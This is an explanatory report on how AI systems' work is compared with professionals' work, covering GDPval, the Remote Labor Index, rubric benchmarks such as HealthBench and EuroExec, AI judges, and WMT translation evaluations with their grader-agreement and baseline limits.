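If agreement is near 75%, the model's score on this test has no room to improve. If it is above 90%, most of the losses reflect real differences in quality, and better models can still score higher.

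Evaluators could also check whether the losses fall on the same deliverables. With three graders for each of 660 deliverables, as in the original study, there would be about two unanimous losses if the losses were purely random errors, and 99 if every loss were real.

The published agreement figure of 70.8% cannot answer the question. It is an average over models from 2025, most of which lost far more often than they won, and the ICLR version repeats it unchanged. It is also lower than every value in the table. Two graders choosing at random, each with an 85% chance of preferring the model, would agree on about 75% of comparisons, so without ties, agreement on a model with an 85% win rate should be higher than 70.8%.

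OpenAI's 84.9% also includes ties. It could consist of about 70% wins and 15% ties, for example. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in those proportions would agree only 66% of the time under the half-credit formula. A researcher would need separate figures for wins and ties, along with the agreement figure for that model, to use the table.

Even graders who agree closely could be making the same mistakes, so the bottom row of the table could reflect a real preference for the professional's work without showing that the work was better.

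Deciding each comparison by majority vote would raise the highest win rate a model could reach, if the graders' errors are independent. With three graders who are each right 82% of the time, a model that is better on every task would win about 91% of comparisons. The original study already had three verdicts on each deliverable, so this would have required no additional grading. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has not stated how many graders took part in the later scoring.

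### Replacing the professional with a stronger model

Patwardhan and colleagues propose replacing the human baseline with a stronger model, which would restore much of the lost contrast between models' scores. Suppose GPT-5.5 beats the professionals in 85% of comparisons, and a new model beats GPT-5.5 in 70%. On the Elo scale, the new model would be expected to beat the professionals in 93%, only 8 points more than GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5 as the baseline, the new model would be 20 points above parity.

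Some evidence suggests that direct comparisons separate strong models. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that in mid-2026 Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by over 100 Elo points on GDPval-AA, where an AI judge compares models with each other. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

The new scores would no longer directly measure how models compare with people. Evaluators could estimate this by linking the comparisons, as in the calculation above, but only if graders' preferences are consistent. A grader might prefer GPT-5.5 to the professional for its thoroughness and the new model to GPT-5.5 for its brevity. But she might not prefer the new model to the professional as much as the Elo scale predicts. Evaluators could check for such inconsistency by including some human deliverables in every round.

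A stronger baseline would not raise the highest level of quality that graders can recognize, though. Patwardhan and colleagues' claim that a win rate has no upper limit is therefore true of the scale, but it is unproven that graders can keep identifying the better work as quality rises.

Brand and Burnham suggest that one reason the ceiling on win rates is unclear is that some tasks may leave little to improve. One GDPval task asks for an email that answers a question about a government retirement plan. Once the answer is correct, complete and easy to read, a better model can hardly do more than tie. A recognition limit also produces ties between strong models, so telling the two causes apart would require someone who knows whether a better deliverable was possible.

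### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval appeared, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI agents' work with professionals' work, on 240 freelance projects, and reported very different results. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI developed the index.

Most of the projects are real jobs that freelancers on Upwork had already completed. They include product animations, musical arrangements and interior designs. The original work took 29 hours on average (median 11.5), and the median price was $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that models cannot train on them.

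The graders are a mix of trained workers and subject experts. They see the client's brief, the input files and both deliverables, and they know which one is the professional's. They judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three graders assess each deliverable, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

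Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics. They found that a deliverable could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked for an overall judgment instead.

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. The problems were usually obvious. Graders found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

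Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the model had by then attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

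The increase is only partly due to better models. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Brand and Burnham write that the original tests, with a one-hour limit and little relevant software, probably understated what the models could do.

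### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5 succeeded in 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.9% and 6.3%, respectively. Both benchmarks count work as good as the professional's as a success, so the treatment of ties does not explain the gap between their results.

The kind of work explains much of the difference in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the usual deliverables are documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index leans heavily toward 3D models, video, architecture and design, where models are weaker. Even on the index, models' early successes included report writing and code for interactive charts.

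Project length seems to matter less than one might expect. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall for projects that took the professional longer, and may even rise slightly.

GDPval's regrading suggests that asking whether a client would accept the work is a looser test than asking which deliverable is better. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, and a second set of graders rated about 71% of its losses as acceptable or better. Its work was therefore good enough to use in about 82% of cases, and its GDPval score would have been much higher if acceptability were the only requirement. The index's standard is harder to meet because it also requires the work to match the professional's.

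Other features of the grading do push scores on the index down. Its graders know which deliverable came from an AI, and they treat the professional's version as the standard for success. A grader who doubts AI could therefore judge borderline work harshly. This bias could hardly explain corrupted files and 8-second videos, but it may matter more as the AI's work improves.

The majority vote also removes most false successes. Suppose each grader independently accepts 10% of bad deliverables. An average of single verdicts would give a useless model a score of 10%, while a majority of three would give it 2.8%. Mazeika and colleagues went further and audited every deliverable that graders had passed, because even a few false successes would distort their estimate of how much AI lowers the cost of the projects. This audit could only lower scores, since it did not recheck failures.

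The index's graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work passed, far more often than GDPval's graders. But two graders who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. When the index's graders compared two AI deliverables and could call a tie, they gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. They preferred opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases, so most of the disagreement was about whether there was a difference.

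The researchers use those comparisons of AI deliverables to calculate Elo ratings, with the professionals fixed at 1,000. A model could score above 1,000, so the ratings avoid the index's baseline limit. In 2025 the best agent scored 509.

An automated judge can become less accurate as the work it grades improves. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' rate of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the human figure, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for the human graders. It still ranked the models largely in the right order.

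The Center attributes the errors to the judge's limited ability to use professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening it.

Human graders face a milder form of the same problem. They spent an average of 11 minutes on each deliverable, about 1/150 of the time the professional had spent on the project. That is enough to catch a video that is far too short. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Claude Fable 5's engagement ring design already needed close inspection. It looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were below professional standard.

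## Scoring against criteria that experts wrote

The Remote Labor Index team gave up on rubrics, but other evaluators have good reasons to keep them. Rubrics avoid the baseline limit. Graders answer many narrow questions instead of one broad one, so a polished layout is less likely to sway the score. Researchers can also see where a deliverable lost points and correct any criterion that turns out to be wrong.

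### Writing, applying and checking the criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model must write the next reply in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. It generated some artificially and got others from people trying to expose weaknesses in models.

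For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per rubric. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) mentions criteria that require certain facts and others that discourage jargon. According to TechRound, a criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for misleading the user, and each reply gets a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4.1 grades the replies.

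The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the criteria. HealthBench gives partial credit. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test of work with electronic health records that has 670 checkpoints across 100 cases. PhysicianBench counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint in that case. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete a case with seven checkpoints only about 70% of the time.

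Some evaluators have the judge consider one criterion at a time. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, the AI judge also gives a short reason for each verdict. Anyone who doubts a score can find the verdicts that produced it, which is rarely possible when a judge gives only an overall preference.

Experts make mistakes when they write criteria, so the criteria need checking. HealthBench Consensus, a part of HealthBench, contains only criteria that at least two physicians validated. For *EuroExec*, the test of European executive decisions, a language model screened the experts' drafts. One draft question required a Spanish taco chain to use the same menu in every restaurant, but its checklist gave credit for proposing regional solutions.

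### A sound memo that earns few points

A graded example from *EuroExec* shows how a good argument can receive no credit. The head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo recommending one of three plans. The chain has annual revenue of €12 billion and operating earnings of €720 million. Its debt is 3.5 times those earnings and may not exceed 4 times. The board wants higher margins and 20% more revenue within five years. The plans are to build 300 stores in northern Italy, enter a joint venture there, or invest mainly in Germany and run a small Italian pilot.

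The model recommended the German plan. It calculated that the chain could borrow only another €360 million, while the 300 stores would cost €1.45 billion. None of the eight checklist items mentions the debt limit, so this calculation earned no credit of its own. Most of the items require forecasts, such as Italy's contribution to revenue, capital spending in each of the five years and the effect on labor costs. Two graders gave the memo 2 and 1.5 points out of 8.

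The memo never fully explained where the extra revenue would come from, and both graders gave it low marks for reasoning. But a better memo might have scored about the same. It could have argued that any five-year forecast for Italy would be guesswork before the pilot had run, and instead listed the sales, labor costs and debt level that the pilot must achieve before the board commits more money. Many boards would consider this a sound way to handle an uncertain investment. A grader might award it 1 point for a clear recommendation, 1 for covering the main risks and half a point for discussing job losses, for a total of 2.5 out of 8, or 31%.

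Graders also score each answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities: subject knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality. An answer counts as solving the question if it averages at least 3 on these and meets at least 60% of the checklist. The pilot memo would fail even with a 5 for every quality, because it meets less than 60% of the checklist.

A bad memo could pass. If a memo recommended borrowing the full cost of the 300 stores at once and supplied every figure on the checklist, it would earn 8 out of 8. A careful grader would give it 1 for reasoning because the plan breaks the debt limit, but with 4 for each of the other qualities, the memo would average 3.4 and count as solved.

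The checklist did make the verdicts more repeatable. One grader gave the real memo an average of 4.2 on the general qualities and the other gave it 1.8, but their checklist scores were only half a point apart. The flaw is also easy to fix once somebody notices it, since the researchers could add an item about the debt limit and regrade the answers.

### Physicians and models on HealthBench

OpenAI also had physicians answer HealthBench conversations, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the results. With models from September 2024, physicians who edited a model's answer raised its score, while physicians who wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 matched or beat the physicians' answers on accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and following instructions.

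People often summarize this as physicians being able to improve the 2024 answers but not the April 2025 ones. The claim about the 2024 answers is well supported, and National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) also reports it. The claim about the 2025 answers is less certain, because neither account gives scores for edited versions of them.

If editing did stop helping, the newer answers may have been too good for physicians to improve, or the physicians may have made improvements that the rubrics did not reward. For example, a physician might delete three unlikely diagnoses so that a worried patient notices the instruction to call an ambulance. If the rubric gives points for mentioning those diagnoses, the better answer scores lower. Edits to the 2024 answers were more likely to raise scores because those answers left out more of what the criteria required.

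A rubric written by physicians can rank a model above physicians because people who can list ten things a good answer should contain don't necessarily include all ten when they write one. If a physician includes six and a model includes eight, the model scores higher by the physicians' own standard. The higher score is good evidence that the model covers more of what physicians ask for, but weaker evidence that it has better medical judgment, which includes knowing what to leave out. OpenAI also notes that physicians don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favor the models.

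A later comparison relied less on prewritten criteria. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and web access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated 3,500 answers, from these physicians and several models, on general qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians on every quality and found that it missed warning signs less often. This makes it less likely that the models lead on HealthBench only because of its rubrics. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself and doesn't say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model.

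### HealthBench Professional and the length of answers

In 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, a document or medical research. About a third of the cases come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. This selection should put the models at a disadvantage to physicians, since nobody searched for cases that physicians would get wrong.

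Even so, physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

These scores include a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and makes the opposite adjustment for shorter answers. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost 3.5 points from its raw score of 68.2. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than GPT-6 Astra, 58.4 to 56.9, but GPT-6 Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5 after the correction.

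Rubrics can replace one superficial influence on grading with another. Better formatting helped a model win comparisons on GDPval, while extra text can earn rubric points on HealthBench. But in *EuroExec*, length had almost no correlation with either checklist scores or general quality, and GPT-5.5's very long answers seem to have lowered its marks for communication.

OpenAI now believes HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the strongest models. At a noise ceiling, models lose points mostly because the criteria or grading are inconsistent, and better answers would not recover those points. The corrected score rose by 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but by only 1.8 on HealthBench. OpenAI also found that gains on the newer test predicted gains on its other evaluations much better than gains on HealthBench did.

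If OpenAI is right, the rubric limit on HealthBench is far below 100, and a reader who sees a score of 58 could easily overestimate how much scores can still improve. The results for HealthBench Consensus suggest why the limit is so low. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 95.5 on those criteria, so they must lose most of their points on criteria that fewer physicians have endorsed. Some of these may be demanding requirements that only a specialist would think of, and others may be one physician's personal preference.

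### Experts who answer their own questions

*EuroExec* seems to contradict HealthBench, because its experts beat every model by a wide margin. The researchers recruited 47 people with experience in finance, marketing, business or product management, who wrote the 413 questions and a checklist of 5 to 10 items for each, then spent more than 4,000 hours grading the answers. The experts solved 92.4% of the questions, compared with 56.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 51.3% for GPT-5.5.

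The experts answered only 33 of the questions. Fable 5 solved 39.4% of those 33, so the gap on the same questions is even wider than in the headline figures. But each expert had written both the question they answered and its checklist. Two other experts graded each answer without knowing who had produced it. This prevents open favoritism, but the expert who answered still knew exactly what the graders would look for.

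The scores fit this explanation. On those 33 questions, the experts' answers met 94.9% of the checklist and Fable 5's met 54.8%. On the five general qualities, which don't depend on the checklist, the experts averaged 4.33 out of 5 and Fable 5 averaged 4.04. The experts' lead on these qualities is only slightly larger than Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5, which averaged 3.80.

The researchers' selection of questions also widened the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, attempted each question, and another model graded it against the checklist. If Haiku met more than 60% of the items on average, the expert had to rewrite the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question. Haiku met 96% of one rejected checklist, which required a single recommendation that fit the budget and rested on a consistent standard, as any good memo should provide. The remaining items may capture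 knowledge that models lack, or they may be harder to guess. No one removed items that human experts found too easy.

The graders' preferences are stronger evidence that the experts' answers were better. The graders ranked the expert's answer first 74% of the time and Fable 5's 9% of the time. Having scored the answers against the checklist may have influenced their rankings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The experts' answers were probably better overall, though by less than a gap of 53 percentage points suggests.

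A fairer test would have experts answer questions their colleagues wrote, without seeing the checklist. Their solve rate could be much lower than 92%. Physicians scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, which is consistent with this if other physicians wrote the rubrics used to grade them, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

### How often graders agree on a rubric score

EuroExec's graders agreed with each other more on checklists than on general quality. The correlation between two graders' scores was 0.52 for checklists and 0.29 for general quality, so even on checklists they disagreed a lot.

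In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to work by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, apply the same rubrics. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were within 1 point on a five-point diagnosis scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other rubrics.

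| What was graded | Agreement between physicians | Agreement of the best AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment and management decisions | 95% | 84% |
| Diagnoses of difficult published cases | 92% | 87% |
| Diagnoses of emergency patients | 88% | 91% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% |
| Diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% |

The physicians agreed least on consultation notes and diagnostic reasoning, where they had to judge how well someone explained their thinking. The two diagnosis tasks also use a generous definition of agreement, since a score of 3 counts as agreeing with a 2, 3 or 4.

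The last column overstates how well the AI judges do, because the best judge differs from task to task. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28–30% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 gave average scores of 57% and 59%, while physicians gave 74%. All of them used the same published rubric, so its wording left a lot to the grader's interpretation.

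Buckley and colleagues found that a model could learn some of this unwritten standard from examples. They trained a smaller judge, PrecepTron, on 93 physician-scored answers to two of the diagnostic cases, and its agreement on the 19-point rubric rose from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies, but it learns the panel's biases along with its standards.

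The same study suggests that rubrics can give too much credit as well as too little. GPT-5 received only the first 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each case, some of which run to more than 1,000 words. It still earned at least 80% of the available points on all four diagnostic reasoning cases. In the published cases, its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time, but its first choice was right only 12% of the time. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses. PrecepTron's lenient grading may have contributed a little, but a model should not be able to score this well on a test of clinical reasoning without most of the evidence.

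Physicians disagree even when they can see a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer, and the physicians' average kappa was 0.61. The strongest AI judge came close to the physicians' level of agreement, but four of the five models tested for self-preference rated their own answers more favorably than models from other families did. Buckley and colleagues found no such pattern in their three judges.

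The physicians could also decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise, and they did so more often on questions that seemed harder. Seven of the nine AI judges declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. An option to abstain shows evaluators where some graders can't judge an answer, but not the gaps in expertise that graders don't know they have.

### How quickly rubric scores rise

Rubric scores for business work are also climbing quickly. APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, covers tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 5, a leading model in mid-2026, scores 65.8%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, scores 73.5%, which closes almost a quarter of the gap to 100%. The highest score is 75.5%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. If each of the next two generations closed the same share of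 the remaining gap, Opus would reach about 84%. The margins of error are around ±5 points, so the leading models are already hard to tell apart.

The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%, as OpenAI believes it is for HealthBench. On APEX-1, Mercor's test of shorter text tasks, the five best models score between 73.1% and 75.6%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scores slightly below Muse Spark 1.2. The models may be failing the same difficult criteria, or they may be losing points for answers that a different expert would accept. Mercor could check by asking experts who did not write the rubrics to review the points that the best models lost. If those experts would often have awarded the points, a better model would have little room to score higher.

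## Professional translators marking machine and human translations

Researchers who evaluate translations rarely write new criteria for each text. Their graders look for whatever is wrong with a translation, so nobody has to predict its faults. The field also has an unusually long record of comparing machines with professionals. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, began as a workshop in 2006. In recent years its organizers have hired agencies to translate many of the test texts and have evaluated the results alongside the machines' translations. The professional's version, called the *human reference*, serves as the human baseline.

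### Marking and weighting errors

The most detailed method in regular use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), described in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). A professional translator reads the source text and a translation in context, without being told whether a person or a machine wrote the translation. She highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. She rates the error as major if it significantly changes the meaning, or minor if it is noticeable but does not.

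A formula turns the marks into a score. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so lower scores are better. Other versions also weight errors by category.

Suppose a German email says "Die Sitzung wurde auf Donnerstag verschoben, weil der Vorsitzende krank ist."

| Translation | Errors | Score |
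|---|---|---|
| The meeting has been moved to Tuesday because the chair is ill. | 1 major (wrong day) | 5 |
| The meeting were moved to Thursday because the chair are ill. | 2 minor (grammar) | 2 |
| The meeting has been moved to Thursday because the chair is ill. | None | 0 |
| The chair is ill, so the meeting is now on Thursday. | None | 0 |

The first translation reads well but scores worst, because a reader would turn up on the wrong day. The last two tie at zero, even if most colleagues would prefer one of them. MQM avoids the baseline limit because it scores each translation separately. But like a rubric, it has a best possible score, which is zero errors.

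Since 2024, WMT has mostly used Error Span Annotation (ESA), a cheaper method. Annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categorizing them further, and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. They could in principle use this score to credit merits beyond the absence of errors, but having just searched for errors, they may give little weight to anything else.

Professional translators often disagree about which of two translations is better. Song and colleagues measured translators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With MQM, alpha was only 0.22 for Chinese–English and 0.23 for English–German. The researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which made the comparisons hard.

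Annotators disagree partly because they overlook errors. When two systems made the same error, annotators who saw the translations separately marked it consistently 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had rated sentences one at a time, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the system's translations and professionals'.

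Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the same translations. The translators showed no significant preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but preferred the human version when judging whole documents. For example, a system might translate a company's name in two ways, which a translator who saw only one sentence wouldn't notice.

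Antonio Toral and colleagues found two more problems. Some of the Chinese texts were themselves translations from English, which favored the machine, and professional translators distinguished human from machine work better than non-experts did. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues used MQM to compare professionals with crowd workers on a larger scale. Crowd workers had ranked the output of some machine systems above the human translations, but professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

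The parity result therefore depended on who graded the translations and how much of the text they saw. WMT has since applied some of these lessons. Its recent test texts were all originally written in the source language, and annotators see each passage in the context of its document.

### Human references in the yearly campaigns

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the human reference's rank in WMT's MQM evaluations from 2022 to 2024. The official results for the last two years in the table are in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The "top group" contains the translations that WMT's statistical tests place first, and it can include several systems.

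| Year | Method | Result for the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | MQM | First in 5 of 6 language pairs |
| 2024 | MQM | First in 0 of 3 |
| 2024 | ESA | In the top group in 7 of 11 |
| 2025 | Mostly ESA | In the top group in 6 of 15 |

Machines have clearly gained on the references, but a reference's rank also depends on its quality. In 2023 the Chinese–English reference placed 12th of 16, while the references for the other two language pairs came first. In 2024 WMT had two professional translations for English–German, which placed sixth and ninth of 19.

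Across the three years, annotators marked at least one error in 19–87% of the reference's segments (typically sentences or paragraphs), depending on the language pair. These shares are a poor guide to rank. The English–Spanish reference of 2024 had the lowest share of segments with errors but placed eighth of 15, because the best machines' translations were almost flawless.

In the ESA evaluation, the same Spanish and German references made the top group. The two results are compatible, since ESA may have been too imprecise to separate the references from the systems that MQM ranked above them. Popov and colleagues report that annotators spent a median of 34 seconds per segment on ESA.

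In 2025 the human reference made the top group in five of the six language pairs annotated by professional translators or linguists with experience of the task. It did so in one of the nine pairs annotated by a university's linguists, researchers and students, or by skilled workers from a crowdsourcing platform. This fits Freitag and colleagues' finding that professionals value human translations more. But the languages and translation agencies also differed, so the annotators may not be the cause.

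A later experiment shows that even professionals' rankings can be unstable. In the 2025 test, the human reference translation for English–Japanese had been alone in the top group. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, asked other professional translators to mark 97 segments from that test, showing them one to four translations at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and another system, Algharb, scored above the human reference in all four arrangements. Gemini's lead was 4.9 points with one translation on screen and 1.4 with four. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, so a small lead is weak evidence. The new sample also left out the fiction included in the original test.

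WMT (2026) planned to show annotators several translations at once in the 2026 campaign. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the rankings from the published scores. Human translation from scratch ranked first among 44 systems. Human *post-editing*, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, ranked eighth when every segment counted equally and second when every document counted equally.

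The second method gives far more weight to recorded speech, because each recording is a single segment while a software document can have dozens. Machines translate recorded speech less well than plain text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

The ranking also depends on the scoring formula. Translations from scratch had 0.30 major and 0.92 minor errors per segment, and post-edited ones had 0.36 and 0.45. With 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, post-editing would have a slightly lower penalty per segment (2.25 against 2.42), although annotators' overall scores favored translation from scratch. But annotators marked partly different texts for each system, and human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs. Kanojia and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive only.

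An AI judge reversed the annotators' order of the two human entries. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), it ranked post-editing at or near the top in every language pair, with an average rank of 1.3, and translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3. Its developers suggested that the judge might reward polish or might penalize the freer choices people make when they don't start from a machine's draft. They said only human judgments could show which explanation was right. The human scores support the second, since annotators ranked the freer translations first.

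### Accuracy, fluency and time

The 2024 results change when graders have more time. Popov and colleagues hired 13 professional translators to mark English–Russian translations from that year's WMT, comparing the human reference with the output of the seven best machines. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment of each translation, about 11 times as long as WMT's annotators. They found 4.7 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators found 0.65. They also gave separate scores out of 100 for accuracy (faithfulness to the source) and fluency (how correct and natural the Russian was).

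| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

The two best machine translations were more accurate than the professional's, but the professional's Russian was the most fluent of all eight versions. Which translation ranks first therefore depends on how accuracy and fluency are weighted. Meaning errors were about half as common as other errors but more severe, so accuracy counts for more under MQM's formula. Both machine translations score better than the professional's under that formula, though Claude's lead is tiny. WMT's own annotators, however, had marked fewer weighted errors in the professional's translation than in any other.

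More time also made it easier to tell the translations apart. The overall scores from WMT's annotators put seven of the eight translations in one group and the eighth in another, while the slower graders' scores separated them into seven groups. The near tie in the original evaluation therefore came more from hurried work than from a limit on what translators can recognize.

Some of the additional marks may still be matters of taste. The slower graders caught 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, which suggests that they were careful. But most texts had only one such grader, so nobody knows whether a second would have marked the same 4.7 errors. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among the eight but did not rank first. All the systems date from 2024, and newer ones may have closed the gap in fluency.

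### What it means to beat the reference

These results show that experts sometimes rank a machine's work above a professional's, even when they don't know which is which. This is evidence against the idea that graders automatically treat their own profession's work as the highest standard.

But the reference is one agency's translation, produced under ordinary working conditions, and its quality varies. In 2024, WMT's organizers used an AI judge to check the references before the evaluation. The agency responsible for Russian improved its translations after seeing the scores, but the one responsible for Hindi insisted its work was flawless. Annotators later placed the Hindi reference in the third group.

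A translator who finds a wrong date in the human reference translation and none in the machine's version can correctly prefer the machine's. She only has to notice a slip she might have made herself. Her preference doesn't show that she could choose between two translations that are both better than her best work, which is where a limit on her ability to recognize quality would matter.

Error marking is also poorly suited to that choice, because two translations without errors get the same score. In the 2025 results, for example, fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text, even though literary translation has a reputation for difficulty. In seven of the 12 language pairs with ESA scores for fiction, the best machine scored above 95 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that a translation can be technically free of errors without capturing the author's voice. The fiction may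 also have been easier to translate, because they selected difficult texts for news, speech and social media but had too few stories to do the same for fiction.

Evaluators may soon have fewer human references to compare with. Ten of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied had none in 2026. For a related task that year, WMT told participants that any references would be machine translations, either post-edited by people or selected by software. Such references would not be an independent human baseline.

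### Harder texts

One response to machines' near-perfect scores is to choose harder texts. Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that Lorenzo Proietti and colleagues argued in 2025 that WMT's tests had become too easy. Almost all the scores that human graders gave the top systems of 2024 were between 90 and 100. To choose texts for its 2025 test, WMT adopted the group's method, which uses a model to predict from the source text alone how well machines will translate it. Even the best system then often scored below 90 on a segment, although on most segments at least one system scored above 90.

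The first version of the Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) has 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Volunteers look for texts that machines mistranslate. For each text they write a correct translation and one or more rules that describe the mistake to check for. They can submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations break a rule and their own translation breaks none.

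One sentence to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The leading models all used a feminine word for "nurses", although holders of a men's record must be men. A rule tells the grader to check for this. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every rule on about 40% of the 911 texts in the test set. Volunteers kept only texts that most machines got wrong, so this figure does not measure ordinary performance.

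Twenty-two people fluent in the relevant languages, though not necessarily professional translators, scored a sample of 317 examples from the benchmark twice, first without the rules and then with them.

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Difference | 4.4 | 22.7 |

Without help, the graders scored the machine's translations almost as high as the human's, even though the texts were chosen because machines fail at them. They could evidently understand many of the errors once somebody pointed them out. This supports Leike's argument that flaws are easier to confirm than to find.

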